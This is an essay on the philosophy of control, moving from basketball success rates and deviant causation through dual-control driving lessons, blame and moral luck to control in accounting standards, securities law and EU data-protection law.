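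One could also deny Colin control on the grounds that he didn't know what he was doing. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese hold that people are in control of what they are doing exactly when they know, through exercising their know-how, that they are doing it. Kelley (2024), in *Separating Action and Knowledge*, replies that control and knowledge both come in degrees, and that there is no reason why enough of one should always bring enough of the other. In an example of Donald Davidson's, someone writes hard enough to make ten carbon copies at once. The writer may have enough control to be doing this intentionally without enough evidence to know that all ten are coming out. Carter and Shepherd also reject theories of this kind and argue that control can exclude luck without requiring knowledge. Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, add that intentional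 action and knowledge tolerate different amounts of failure in similar circumstances. Nora, for example, has a 40 per cent success rate, so she can't know as the ball leaves her hand that she is scoring, but the coach is still right to choose her.

### Still air, wind and a crowd

Colin is easy to rank below Nora because he is worse in all conditions. Two good players can be harder to compare. Suppose Nora and Ines take free throws on an outdoor court. Nora's high, slow shot drifts in the wind. Ines throws flatter, but she loses concentration when people shout at her.

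| Conditions | Nora's success rate | Ines's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Still air, nobody watching | 90% | 75% |
| Wind, nobody watching | 45% | 65% |
| Still air, hostile crowd | 80% | 55% |

If the three conditions are equally common, Nora averages about 72 per cent and Ines 65. Now suppose a proportion w of all free throws are taken in wind, and the rest are split evenly between the other two conditions. Nora then averages 85 − 40w per cent, while Ines averages 65 per cent whatever the value of w. Their averages are equal when w is one half, so Nora has more control on a court where it is windy less than half the time, and Ines has more on a windier court.

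Shepherd's paper names several of these comparisons. Narrow control is an agent's success rate when the surroundings stay constant and only the agent's own condition varies, for instance through tiredness or distraction. Wide control is the rate when the surroundings vary too. Control is hot when the agent has some motive, such as fear, that tends to interfere with the plan, and cold when the agent has no such motive. Shepherd illustrates the hot case with Nic, who makes 91 per cent of his free throws. Nic misses one with no time left, his team one point behind and the gym full of screaming fans. He wanted to score as much as anyone could, so more desire would not have helped. He lacked the ability to calm his nerves and shoot as he normally does.

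Shepherd rejects combining all the well-selected sets of circumstances into one to find a player's true level of control, because the combined figure often conceals the explanation. A coach who knew only Ines's figure of 65 per cent would not know that crowds are her problem, or what she should practise. For Shepherd, an agent's control over an outcome consists of the figures for all the sets together, which might be 0.8 across one, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. There is therefore sometimes no clear answer to who has more control. People who say that one player has more control than another are usually assuming some normal conditions, or speaking loosely.

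### Can the hearer's purpose choose the circumstances?

A similar problem arises for fragility. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman imagine one object that giants can break easily but no human can, and another that breaks under very light pressure, which giants are too clumsy to apply. Even if the two objects broke in the same proportion of all possible cases, humans would call the second one fragile, and giants the first. Manley and Wasserman suggest giving more weight to the cases that matter to the speakers.

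The functional account makes it natural to do the same for control, using the circumstances in which the hearer would rely on the agent. A coach choosing a player for an indoor final in front of a hostile crowd should look at the third row of the table, where Nora has more control. A coach choosing a player for a game on a windy seafront should look at the second row, where Ines has more. The coach's purpose determines which row is relevant, but it doesn't change the figures in that row, which are facts about the players.

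This works less well when one statement has many hearers. A sports reporter who writes that Ines has excellent control does not know where the readers will want Ines to play. As with Craig's informants, a recommendation meant for everybody would have to satisfy the most demanding reader, so it would require a good success rate in every row. If a good rate were 60 per cent, Nora would fall short of it in the wind and Ines in front of the crowd. Neither would count as having control, even though each would be a sensible choice for some games.

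Even a single hearer with a clear purpose may not know which circumstances to use. Shepherd imagines Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. People will expect him to do badly if they consider how he performs when this anxious, but well if they consider how he performs when this rested. Someone who wants to know only whether he will succeed this time has reason to consider both. To judge what happens on a particular occasion, Shepherd starts from the actual situation and includes all of its relevant features, which together form what he calls a comprehensive set of circumstances. Deciding which features are relevant and how far they may vary takes judgement. For instance, Colin scores every time if every detail of his shot is held fixed, including the exact motion of his hands.

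A purpose that involves relying on someone also gives no guidance when nobody is going to rely on anyone. A spectator wondering how much to admire Colin's basket, for example, doesn't plan to put him on a team. To decide whether the basket was luck, the spectator has to consider other shots Colin might have taken, and the nature of the shot suggests which ones.

### The climber and the rope

Success rates measure the control that agents possess, but a player with a great deal of control can still score by luck. Nora's hand might slip and the ball bounce off a lamp post into the basket. She possesses control over her shots but does not exercise it in making that one. In Shepherd's first attempt at a definition, an agent exercises control to the degree that the agent's behaviour matches the plan, provided that the plan causes the behaviour non-deviantly.

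In one of Shepherd's examples, Becky wants to put the ball through the net without touching the rim. One shot hits the back of the rim and drops in after an odd bounce. Another comes closer to a clean shot but rolls out. Shepherd holds that Becky should get no credit for the odd bounce, even though she scored.

Davidson's story of the climber is the best-known case of deviant causation. A climber holding another man on a rope intends to kill him by letting go. Forming this intention unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His intention caused what he intended, but he did not let go intentionally. The fluke can also come after the agent acts, as when a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise startles a herd of pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

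Such cases are a problem for causal theories of action. As Di Nucci explains Davidson's theory, someone flips a switch intentionally only if the action is caused by a suitable attitude, such as wanting to light the room, together with a belief that flipping the switch will light it. The climber's case shows that the right cause is not enough, and that it must also work in the right way. Di Nucci concludes that philosophers should stop trying to repair causal theories. Shepherd wants to keep them, but cannot define the right way as "in a controlled way" without circularity, since the definition of exercising control already mentions non-deviant causation.

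Shepherd avoids the circularity by relying on the possession of control, which he has defined in terms of success rates. A plan causes behaviour non-deviantly if it is among the behaviour's causes, if the match between plan and behaviour is within the agent's normal range across the comprehensive set of circumstances for the actual case, and if, across that set, the causal route the behaviour took leads to a match that close often enough when the agent's behaviour takes it. An attack of nerves might equally have made the climber freeze or grip the rope harder, so that route does not often lead to what he plans. An agent exercises control to the degree that behaviour meeting these conditions matches the plan.

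The paper adds a principle about noise. Suppose Dwight, who makes half of his free throws, makes one and misses the next, and nothing relevant differs in how he produced the two shots. Shepherd says he exercised the same degree of control both times.

In one of several objections Shepherd considers, the climber's grip is so weak that he will drop the rope if he takes a deep breath or glances up the cliff. Even the attack of nerves then seems to be a reliable route to success. Shepherd replies that if the climber planned to let go in a certain way, his behaviour may still fail to match his plan. But the plan could be simpler. Suppose an angel balanced on the head of a pin intends to fall, and its intentions produce only random movements. Any movement will make it fall, so it succeeds every time, and Shepherd accepts that its intention causes the fall non-deviantly. The angel has perfect reliability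 but no range, since it would also fall if it intended to lean to the left. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) would deny it control for another reason, because its definition excludes reliability that random chance alone could achieve.

Colin succeeds only 4 per cent of the time, so his successes are abnormal, but Shepherd argues that this need not make them deviant. If an agent's successes come about by a different route from the failures, one should examine the two routes separately. If they come about by the same route, neither is deviant, and the agent has had some luck. Colin's basket probably came about by the same route as his misses. His throw sent the ball roughly where he aimed it, and he was lucky that it went in.

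A player called Kawhi might score in an odd way, with every shot bouncing several times on the rim before dropping in. For Shepherd, this is a normal route to success for Kawhi if the bounces reliably end in a basket. By the same reasoning, a climber whose nerves loosened his grip whenever he intended to let go would be letting go non-deviantly. That is hard to accept as an account of action, although the man he is holding on the rope would have just as much reason to fear his intention as if he let go in the ordinary way.

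Kim Frost criticises Shepherd's solution in *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd, 2021), a set of comments from a conference session. Frost argues that people probably already have to know which cases are deviant to choose the right circumstances, so Shepherd has bypassed the problem without solving it. This matters if the aim is to define intentional action in terms that don't presuppose it, but it matters less for the functional account, whose defenders can assume that people recognise a fluke.

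Frost also denies that intentional action requires as much control as Shepherd thinks. In Frost's example, a man with late-stage Parkinson's disease shoots clumsily and blindly into a dark room where he hopes his victim is. Frost says that if the victim dies, this is first-degree murder, even though the killer could not reliably do it again. Frost seems to be right that it is murder, but it doesn't follow that the man had control over where his bullets went. Someone who wanted to know whether he could hit a target would be misled if told that he had such control.

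Kelley offers a way to reconcile these judgements, agreeing that a novice who makes a very long basket largely by luck does not do so intentionally, but arguing that how much control intentional action requires depends partly on ethical considerations, broadly understood to include all practical norms. The killing might then count as intentional at a success rate far too low for a basketball shot. A jury would have good reason to set the standard that low, since the man did what he could to kill someone, but a coach who did so would end up choosing Colin.

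## A driving lesson with dual controls

Juries decide whether to hold someone to account for what has already happened, while coaches decide whom to rely on next. In a driving lesson, the person to hold to account and the person to rely on next can be different people.

A learner is driving a car with a second steering wheel on the instructor's side. At a junction she wants to turn right, so she signals, turns her wheel and brings the car round. The instructor never touches his wheel. But he also wants the car to go right, and if she had shown any inclination to steer elsewhere, he would have taken over and turned right himself. (Ordinary dual-control cars only have extra pedals, so a real instructor would find it easier to stop the car than to steer it.)

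Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses cars like this one to distinguish two kinds of control, as part of a theory he developed with Mark Ravizza. Drivers have guidance control insofar as they actually guide the car in a certain way, and regulative control insofar as they also have the power to guide it in a different way. In an ordinary car, drivers have both. The learner has only guidance control, because the car will go right whatever she tries to do. Fischer writes of a similar case, in which faulty steering takes the place of the instructor: "I control the car, but I do not have control over the car." The word "over" alone would convey this distinction to few speakers, but it becomes clear when one asks what would have happened if the learner had steered left.

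### Blame without alternatives

The lesson follows the pattern of a thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Frankfurt used it to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (Fischer, 2012) gives a version in which a man called Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for someone other than Obama, the chip will make him decide to vote for Obama and do it. Jones votes for Obama for his own reasons, and the chip does nothing. He could not have voted otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible for his vote as he would have been without the chip. Frankfurt argues that removing Black from the story would not change what Jones did or why he did it.

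Suppose the learner sees a neighbour she dislikes standing by a deep puddle just round the corner, and she turns right to soak him. The instructor cannot see the neighbour and only wants to keep to the route. "The instructor would have turned right anyway" would be a poor excuse, since that had nothing to do with why she turned.

An example from Carolina Sartorio makes the verdict less certain. Someone who wants a victim on a railway line to die diverts a runaway train onto a side track, believing that a piece of the main track is missing. The side track rejoins the main one before it reaches the victim, and the train kills him. If the piece really was missing, the culprit is responsible for the death. If somebody had secretly repaired the track, the victim would have died anyway, and Sartorio judges that the culprit is responsible for acting with a bad intention but not for the death. By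 the same reasoning, the learner might be to blame for trying to soak the neighbour but not for his getting wet. Fischer replies that such cases affect what someone is responsible for, not whether they are responsible for anything. The learner is then still to blame for something, but Fischer concedes that an unused backup can affect what that is.

### What guidance requires

On Fischer's account, an agent has guidance control of an action when it comes from a process, or "mechanism", that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Hypnosis and direct manipulation of the brain are typical examples of processes that are not the agent's own. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, explain that for Fischer and Ravizza, ownership is partly historical. As people grow up, they begin to see their actions as theirs and accept authorship of them, and only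 then can they have guidance control.

To test for responsiveness, one keeps the kind of process the same and asks what the agent would do if there were reason to act differently. A strongly responsive agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. This is too much to require for blame, because it would excuse a learner who soaks her neighbour knowing that she should not. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the agent has a reason to do otherwise and acts on it. This seems too little, since it would include someone who drove straight on to avoid a £50 fine but saw no reason to avoid a £100 one. Moderate responsiveness requires the agent to recognise reasons in a fairly coherent pattern, and to act on them in at least one possible situation.

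For outcomes beyond the agent's body, Fischer also requires that the outcome be sensitive to how the agent moves. The test leaves out "triggering events", such as the instructor taking over. These are events that did not happen but would have started another chain of causes leading to the same outcome.

| What the learner tries | Ordinary car | Lesson car | Lesson car in Fischer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
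| Steering right | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| Steering left | Goes left | Goes right | Goes left |

The last column is the same as the column for an ordinary car, so the learner has guidance control of the car's turning right.

Some obstacles stay in the test. In another of Fischer's cases, John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. Sharks that he doesn't know about would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds that John is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. The sharks never attack, just as the instructor never steers. But an attack would only have stopped John from interrupting a chain of causes already leading to the drowning; it would not have started a new one. The sharks therefore stay in the test, and no movement John could have made would have saved the child.

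Fischer admits to having no explicit criterion for when two processes are of the same kind, and says the idea of a triggering event is fuzzy at the edges. Frost found much the same difficulty in Shepherd's account of deviant causes. To decide what to leave out, one may already need a view about who is to blame.

### Whom to ask and whom to blame

Turning right is a goal of both the learner and the instructor. If the learner wants to go right, she will almost certainly succeed, because the instructor will correct any mistakes, but if she wants to go left, she will certainly fail. She therefore has great reliability and no range, like the angel that falls off its pin whatever it intends. A friend in the back seat who wants to go left should speak to the instructor, who could turn the car either way. The driving-lesson company PassMeFast says that real dual controls let the instructor "stay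 in control of the vehicle at all times", which presumably includes the times when he does nothing.

On the functional account, then, the instructor controls the car's direction, even though the neighbour has good reason to blame the learner. If people also want to say that the learner controlled the turn, they may be using the word for another purpose, to settle whom they may fairly blame. According to the main rival account, this is the purpose of ascribing control.

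One can tell a story about this function in Craig's style. Suppose the sluice gate opens one night and floods the miller's cellar. The villagers want to know whom to complain to, whom to punish and whom to forgive. They need a label that distinguishes a man who opened the gate out of spite from one who slipped and fell against the lever. The label has to exclude accidents and compulsion, but it can apply to people who could not have put the gate in any other position, because the villagers are not asking anyone to move it. Guidance control would serve this purpose well, whereas the farmer with a dry field needs someone with regulative control.

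Philosophers usually state the link between blame and control as a principle. They discuss it in the debate on moral luck, which is about whether luck can affect what people deserve praise or blame for. According to Dana Nelkin's control principle, people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. Van de Poel and Sand find this too broad, because some kinds of moral assessment hardly involve control, and prefer to say that "people are blameworthy only for things within their control". In *Empathic Control?*, Shoemaker (2022) sets out the leading argument for requiring control, which is that blame usually involves some sanction or harm that needs a justification, and it seems unfair to impose that sanction or harm on people who had no opportunity to avoid it.

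The principle can easily excuse too much. If two learners both look away from the road for a second, and a cyclist is in front of only one of them, the principle suggests blaming them equally. But the situations people face and the characters they bring to them also depend on luck. *Looking for Control* (Eichman, 2005) quotes Thomas Nagel's conclusion that what is under anyone's control then shrinks "to an extensionless point". Michael Zimmerman avoids this with a more modest notion, restricted control, which someone has over an event if they can both bring it about and prevent it. Unrestricted control would also require restricted control over everything the event depends on, including the agent's own birth, so nobody has it.

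The learner lacks even restricted control over the car's turning right, because she cannot prevent it. If she is to blame for the turn, the control principle must be about guidance control, and van de Poel and Sand read it that way. The idea has also reached engineering. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) work towards design requirements for cars that drive themselves part of the time. Beebee and Christensen (2025) discuss the control condition for systems that learn in *Learning autonomous systems, relevant differences, and the control condition on moral responsibility*.

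Settling blame is at most a second function of ascribing control, so the rival account does badly as a general one. The first officer who hears that the captain has control learns who is flying the aircraft, and neither pilot is thinking about blame. A fire can also be out of control without anyone being at fault.

### Coasting downhill

Frankfurt returned to control in *The Problem of Action* (1978), with the example of a driver whose car is rolling downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never intervenes. Frankfurt says the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is prepared to step in and could do so more or less effectively. He was arguing against causal theories of action like Davidson's, and held that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it. A pupil widens to adjust to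 fading light, but the person doesn't guide the adjustment, so it isn't an action. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes that people can be in control of something without actively controlling it.

The functional account explains this easily. A passenger who thinks the car is going too fast can ask the driver to brake, and it makes little difference whether the driver's foot is already on the pedal. The blame account also gives the right answer, since people would blame the driver for letting the car roll into a cyclist, but they would do so because the driver could have braked. On an empty road, where there is nothing to blame anyone for, the passenger still has reason to care whether the driver is in control.

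Guidance in Frankfurt's sense requires an ability to step in, which Fischer's does not. By Frankfurt's standard, the instructor is guiding the car too. Di Nucci similarly concludes in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that Black takes part in what Jones does even while the chip is idle, because Black can still intervene.

Di Nucci also argues that Frankfurt's two ideas are incompatible. Suppose Black wants Jones to kill Smith. The 1969 argument requires that Jones would kill Smith whether or not Black intervened. But if Black took over, Jones would no longer be guiding his own movements, so on the 1978 account the killing would be Black's action, not Jones's. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, although he could not have saved him. One might answer that Black could push Jones into the decision and leave him to carry it out, like someone who grabs the wheel just long enough to make a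 car take the right exit. Di Nucci replies that Jones was about to decide against killing Smith, and would do so after all unless Black kept intervening.

By the same argument, if the learner had steered left and the instructor had overruled her, the car would have turned right but she would not have turned it. She therefore had a choice about her own action, though not about the car's direction. A defender of the functional account could say that she controlled whether she turned the car right, and that people blame her for that. This reply is good but limited, because the neighbour is complaining that he is wet, and he would have been wet whoever turned the car.

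Logan Carter (2023), in *The Coast is Not Clear*, discusses the philosopher Alfred Mele's two variations on the coasting driver. In one, a mind-reading demon would have paralysed the driver as soon as the driver tried to intervene. Mele holds that the coasting is still the driver's action, partly because the driver's intention to coast helps to cause it. The demon has the same role as the instructor, and ascribing control to the driver would again serve only one of the two functions. People could blame this driver for choosing to coast, but it would be no use asking the driver to brake.

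The other driver is able to brake but has resolved to coast no matter what, and Mele takes this to mean that he is not prepared to intervene. Carter replies that in one sense being prepared just means being able, and imagines this driver braking after all when he sees his family across the road. On the functional account, the reckless driver has control throughout, because control depends on what would happen if he made stopping his goal. This is useful to a passenger who has a few seconds to change the driver's mind.

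### Does ability make blame fair?

One function might explain the other. If people avoid blame by making things turn out differently, it might be fair to blame them because they are able to bring the world into line with their goals. Both columns for the lesson car in the table show what the car does for each way the learner steers, and they differ only in the circumstances they include. The friend on the back seat has to consider that the instructor will act if the learner steers left, while the neighbour can ignore the instructor, who did not act. Ascribing control might then always serve to indicate an ability to realise goals, with the hearer's purpose determining which circumstances to include, as it did for the coaches choosing between Nora and Ines.

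This makes the two uses look alike, but it doesn't explain why blame is fair. The argument from fairness was that people need an opportunity to avoid blame, and the learner had no opportunity to keep the neighbour dry, even though she could have done so in a different car. A more natural explanation is that she meant to soak him and did it for her own reasons.

Several people can also share the blame for an outcome that none of them could have changed. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case from Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour some of a substance into a lake, and any two portions are enough to poison it. If one of them had held back, the lake would still have been poisoned, so none of them passes Fischer and Ravizza's test for outcomes. Van de Poel and Sand still think all three are responsible. They tentatively suggest a weaker test, which all three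 pass because it requires only that the person's action make a difference in some possible scenario, such as one where only one of the others pours. But an angler who wanted to save the lake would have had to persuade two of them to hold back, and it would have been misleading to say that any one of them controlled whether the lake was poisoned.

People can also have an opportunity to avoid blame without having control over what they are blamed for. Shoemaker recounts Gary Watson's example of someone who takes a job keeping order at a dance hall and then has no control over an unruly crowd. The hall may fairly fire this person, who could have avoided being fired by turning down the job.

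People also answer for attitudes that they did not choose, such as contempt for someone, amusement at a racist joke or the lack of concern shown by forgetting a friend's birthday. Nobody can decide on the spot to stop being amused. One response, which Shoemaker takes from Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi, is that people have evaluative control over such attitudes, because the attitudes depend, or ought to depend, on their judgements about reasons. Fear of a snake, for example, should disappear when the frightened person learns that the snake is rubber. Hunger does not depend on such judgements, so it makes no sense to ask someone to justify it.

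Shoemaker argues that anyone who accepts evaluative control will need a third kind of control. The host of a loud party may be having so much fun that he never sees his neighbour's inability to sleep as a reason to turn the music down. He has not judged her sleep unimportant, and he cannot will himself to see it as a reason. If he is to blame, and blame requires control, then he must have what Shoemaker calls empathic control, a working capacity to take up other people's perspectives and be moved by what matters to them. A nurse whose capacity for empathy is exhausted after a day with too many suffering patients has an excuse that the host lacks.

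The argument is conditional, and Shoemaker leaves open the option of dropping the control requirement. That option looks attractive on the functional account. Someone who is ashamed of laughing at racist jokes, and wants to stop, may have evaluative control over the amusement without being able to bring it into line with that goal. Friends can offer reasons and hope that they work, but they cannot rely on a request to change the reaction. Calling this capacity "control" seems mainly to preserve the principle that blame requires control.

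Forms of responsibility other than blame require different amounts of control. Van de Poel and Sand imagine someone who suddenly slaps a companion during a conversation. The companion may fairly demand an explanation if they reasonably suspect that the person had control over the slap, even if it turns out to have been a kind of seizure. If the slap caused an injury, the person may also have to help and call a doctor, which requires control over what they do next but not over the slap.

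Van de Poel and Sand hold that forward-looking responsibility requires control closer to that of Frankfurt's coasting driver. The director of a transport company is responsible for seeing to it that passengers travel safely. The director must know of a process that achieves this, such as hiring qualified drivers and having the vehicles inspected, and must be able to monitor it and step in so that it works in normal circumstances. A storm or a terrorist attack may still defeat it. The instructor is responsible for the safety of the lesson in the same way, which makes sense because he can brake when the learner doesn't. The ability to realise a goal does help to explain responsibility here, but this is responsibility for a task, and nobody has yet done anything wrong.

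A person can also take on responsibility before she has the control it requires. In another example from van de Poel and Sand, a resident worries about traffic in her neighbourhood but has no power to install speed bumps or lower the speed limit. Others could not reasonably make her responsible for street safety. She can still take on that responsibility herself if she reasonably believes she can gain the necessary control, and then organise her neighbours or run for the city council. Until she wins a seat, anyone who wants a speed bump should still write to the council.

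## A shareholder with 48 per cent of the votes

Accountants and lawyers need a definition of control, which drivers and town councils seldom do. Accountants and lawyers often write down what they need the definition for, so we can compare it with its stated purpose.

The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), known as IFRS 10, is an accounting standard used in many countries. It requires a company that controls others to publish consolidated accounts, which combine their assets, debts and income with its own as if they were one business. If a retailer controls a property company that owes £500 million, an investor who sees only the retailer's own accounts could miss the debt.

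Under the standard, an investor controls a company if and only if it meets three conditions. It must have power, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns. It must be exposed to variable returns, such as dividends that depend on how well the company does. And it must be able to use its power to affect the amount of those returns.

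The first condition is close to the functional account. An investor can have power without ever having used its rights, just as the driving instructor had control without touching the wheel. Power can also count as "current" before the investor can exercise it. In one example, shareholders can change a company's policies only at a meeting, which requires 30 days' notice. An investor whose contract to buy most of the shares completes in 25 days already has power, because the existing shareholders cannot meet before then. If the purchase is six months away, the investor does not have power, because the existing shareholders still have time to change the policies.

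### Counting votes

An investor with more than half of the votes usually has power, but smaller holdings are harder to judge. According to the explanatory notes published by XRB, New Zealand's accounting standards body, companies had applied the earlier rules inconsistently to such holdings, which was one reason for writing a new standard.

In one of the standard's examples, an investor buys 48 per cent of the votes in a company. Thousands of other shareholders own the rest, none with more than 1 per cent and none with any arrangement to consult the others. To outvote the investor, they would have to cast more than nine tenths of their votes against it. Under the standard, the investor therefore has power. It will normally have control too, because a shareholder's dividends normally depend on how the company does.

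In another example, investor A has 45 per cent of the votes, two investors have 26 per cent each, and three have 1 per cent each. Under the standard, A does not have power, because the two holders of 26 per cent can stop it by cooperating. A has only three percentage points less than the investor in the first example, so the different result must come mainly from how the other votes are divided.

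*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains that the Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting how often each voter is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every coalition of shareholders that has a majority and counts how many would lose it if a given shareholder left. The shareholder's voting power is this number divided by the sum of the numbers for all shareholders.

In the second example, any two of the three large shareholders have a majority, since 45 + 26 = 71 and 26 + 26 = 52. No large shareholder has a majority without another, because even A and all three small shareholders together have only 48 per cent. A is therefore decisive when exactly one of the other two large shareholders is in the coalition. There are two ways to choose that shareholder and eight ways to include or leave out the small ones, which makes 16 coalitions. Each of the other two large shareholders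 is also decisive in 16 coalitions.

| Shareholder | Share of the votes | Coalitions in which decisive | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor A | 45% | 16 | One third |
| Second investor | 26% | 16 | One third |
| Third investor | 26% | 16 | One third |
| Each small investor | 1% | 0 | None |

The index gives a very different result for the holder of 48 per cent. Even if only 52 people held the other votes, with 1 per cent each, they could combine in about 4.5 quadrillion ways, and the large shareholder would be decisive in all but 1,432 of them.

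*De Facto Control* (2017) applies the index to the law on corporate nationality, where the usual test counts shares. If three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 per cent and a decision needs 51 per cent, their voting power is 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The smallest shareholder has as much power as the one with 49 per cent, because the largest needs only one of them to win and they cannot win without it. If a decision needs 67 per cent, the two large shareholders each have half the power and the small one has none.

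A shareholder can get its way without being decisive. Suppose everyone except A votes by tossing a coin. A then gets its way three times out of four, since it loses only when both other large investors vote against it. If A tosses a coin too, a holder of 1 per cent gets its way half the time, but this is luck, like Colin's basket, because its vote never changes the result.

### Votes that happen to agree

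Real shareholders don't decide their votes by coin toss. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) points out that they can form voting blocs, and that power indices have not been widely accepted as a measure of how shareholders vote.

In another of the standard's examples, an investor has 35 per cent of the votes, three others have 5 per cent each, and many small shareholders have the rest. At recent meetings, shareholders have cast 75 per cent of all votes, so a majority required more than 37.5 per cent. Under the standard, the investor lacks power, even if it has been getting its way because enough of the others voted as it did. But if the small shareholders are fifty people with 1 per cent each, the investor is decisive in more than 99 per cent of the ways the others can combine.

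The index applies to shareholders who make up their minds independently. If the investor wants to buy a factory from the company at a low price, the others all have the same reason to vote against the sale, and they have enough votes to win. The investor can reliably get only what the others also want or don't much care about, which is less than the index suggests. The standard's conclusion is more useful for judging whether the investor could push through a sale that nobody else wanted. The holder of 48 per cent could do so at the same turnout, because it would have well over half of the votes cast.

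### A fund manager with power but no control

The conditions about returns matter most when someone makes decisions about other people's money. In one example, a fund manager chooses what to buy within a narrow mandate, owns 10 per cent of the fund and receives an ordinary fee. The investors have no rights that could affect these decisions. The manager can direct the fund's activities. Under the standard, however, the manager is an agent, meaning someone who acts mainly for the benefit of others, and so does not control the fund.

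One could defend this by asking whose goals the manager serves. The standard treats the manager as an agent if a single investor can dismiss the manager without giving a reason. An investor who delegates decisions to an agent must count the agent's rights as its own. This fits the functional account, since anyone who fails to persuade the manager can try to persuade the investor who hires and fires the manager.

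The defence does not explain another pair of examples. In both, the fund manager has wide discretion, must act in the interests of all the investors, and can lose the job only for breach of contract. A manager who owns 2 per cent of the fund does not control it, but one who owns 20 per cent might. Yet both managers can buy and sell the same assets, and anyone who wants the fund to sell its tobacco shares should write to the manager in either case.

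The size of the stake matters because, if the manager with 2 per cent had to consolidate the fund, the manager's accounts would include a large portfolio that belonged almost entirely to other people. In the standard, "power" means the ability to direct a company. An investor with power has "control" only if it also has enough at stake for the company to belong in its accounts. Some funds may therefore have no controller in the accounting sense, although somebody decides what they buy.

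### The man behind the scenes

Since 1948 the American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has defined control over a company or person as the power to direct its "management and policies", or to get others to direct them, whether through shares, a contract or anything else. This definition has no condition about returns, so the fund manager seems to have control whatever the size of the stake.

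*How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) traces the definition to two laws that Congress passed in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash. Investors had no good way to find out who controlled a company, and some people used "dummies", who held office or property in name only, to break the rules for them. One congressman said the 1934 law was meant "to catch the man who stands behind the scenes". Congress deliberately left control undefined because it could not list all the ways people might exercise it.

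The laws use control both to decide what investors must be told and to hold controllers liable for what the people and companies under them do. The second use resembles blame, the rival function from the driving lesson. One definition can serve both uses because someone able to direct a company's policies could usually have kept it within the law. CustomsMobile's *§ 230.410* reproduces a rule that allows a company to deny control when its existence is open to reasonable doubt, provided that the company states the facts that might point to it. Investors can then judge for themselves whom the company's managers listen to, even though nobody has conceded that control exists.

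US rules for screening foreign investment are broader still. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control to include power over important matters "whether or not exercised", including power that comes from a dominant minority of the votes. This suits officials who fear a hostile owner, since they care about what the owner could do even if it has done nothing so far.

Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote the article as part of a dispute about shareholders without a majority. Delaware judges had used two approaches to identifying control. One considers everything that gives a person influence over what a company does, including contracts, job titles and personal relationships. In the 1930s, a court using this approach found that Charles Guth, the president of Loft, controlled the company with probably about 11 per cent of its shares. The other concentrates on voting power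 and control of the board. Delaware adopted a version of it by statute in 2025, with a minimum of one third of the votes. Laster calls the first approach "functional", by which he means how courts look for control, not what people gain by ascribing it.

Laster finds that every American statute in the survey takes the first approach. The survey covers only statutes that share the purposes of the judges' rules, which are to reach the people who really exercise power and to stop them from imposing unfair deals on others. It leaves out tax law, where companies can file a joint return only if they meet an ownership threshold of 80 per cent of both votes and value. The threshold is meant to protect government revenue, and a sharp line suits that purpose. Delaware's Supreme Court said in 2005 that the definition of control varies with the context. Laster replies that most of this variation disappears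 when one compares laws with the same purpose, as one would expect if purposes shape definitions.

The statutes' agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many states based their securities laws on the federal ones. Delaware's stricter approach also had its own purpose, which was to let courts dismiss weak lawsuits early. A definition that depends on all the facts makes that difficult, because nobody knows whether a shareholder has control until the court has heard the evidence.

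### A controller who cannot see the data

In EU data protection law, a "controller" is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others. The word suggests someone who can decide what happens to the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, gave the leading judgment in *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018), usually called *Wirtschaftsakademie*.

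Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, had a page on Facebook. When people visited it, Facebook put cookies on their computers that collected information about them and stayed active for two years. Neither Facebook nor the company told visitors about the cookies. The company received only anonymous statistics, on terms it could not negotiate. In 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to take the page down. The company objected that it had no influence over what Facebook did with the data, and that the authority should have acted against Facebook. Two German courts agreed that the company was not responsible.

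The CJEU held that the company was a controller jointly with Facebook. By creating the page, it had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies. The company could also use filters to decide what the statistics covered and to choose the categories of people whose data Facebook would use for them. A joint controller did not need access to the data. The court interpreted the definition broadly because the law's purpose was effective and complete protection, but added that joint responsibility need not be equal.

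The company did have some control in the ordinary sense. It could choose between different statistics, and it could stop Facebook from collecting data through the page by taking the page down, as the authority had ordered. It was also within reach, like a good informant in Craig's story. But it could not switch off the cookies while keeping the page, or make Facebook delete what it had already collected. A visitor who wanted either would have had to ask Facebook.

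The label still gives the visitor rights against the company. Bird & Bird's *What is next after the ECJ ruling on “Joint Control”* explains that under the GDPR, which replaced the older data protection rules in 2018, people can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers. Each controller can also be liable for all the damage unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for what caused it.

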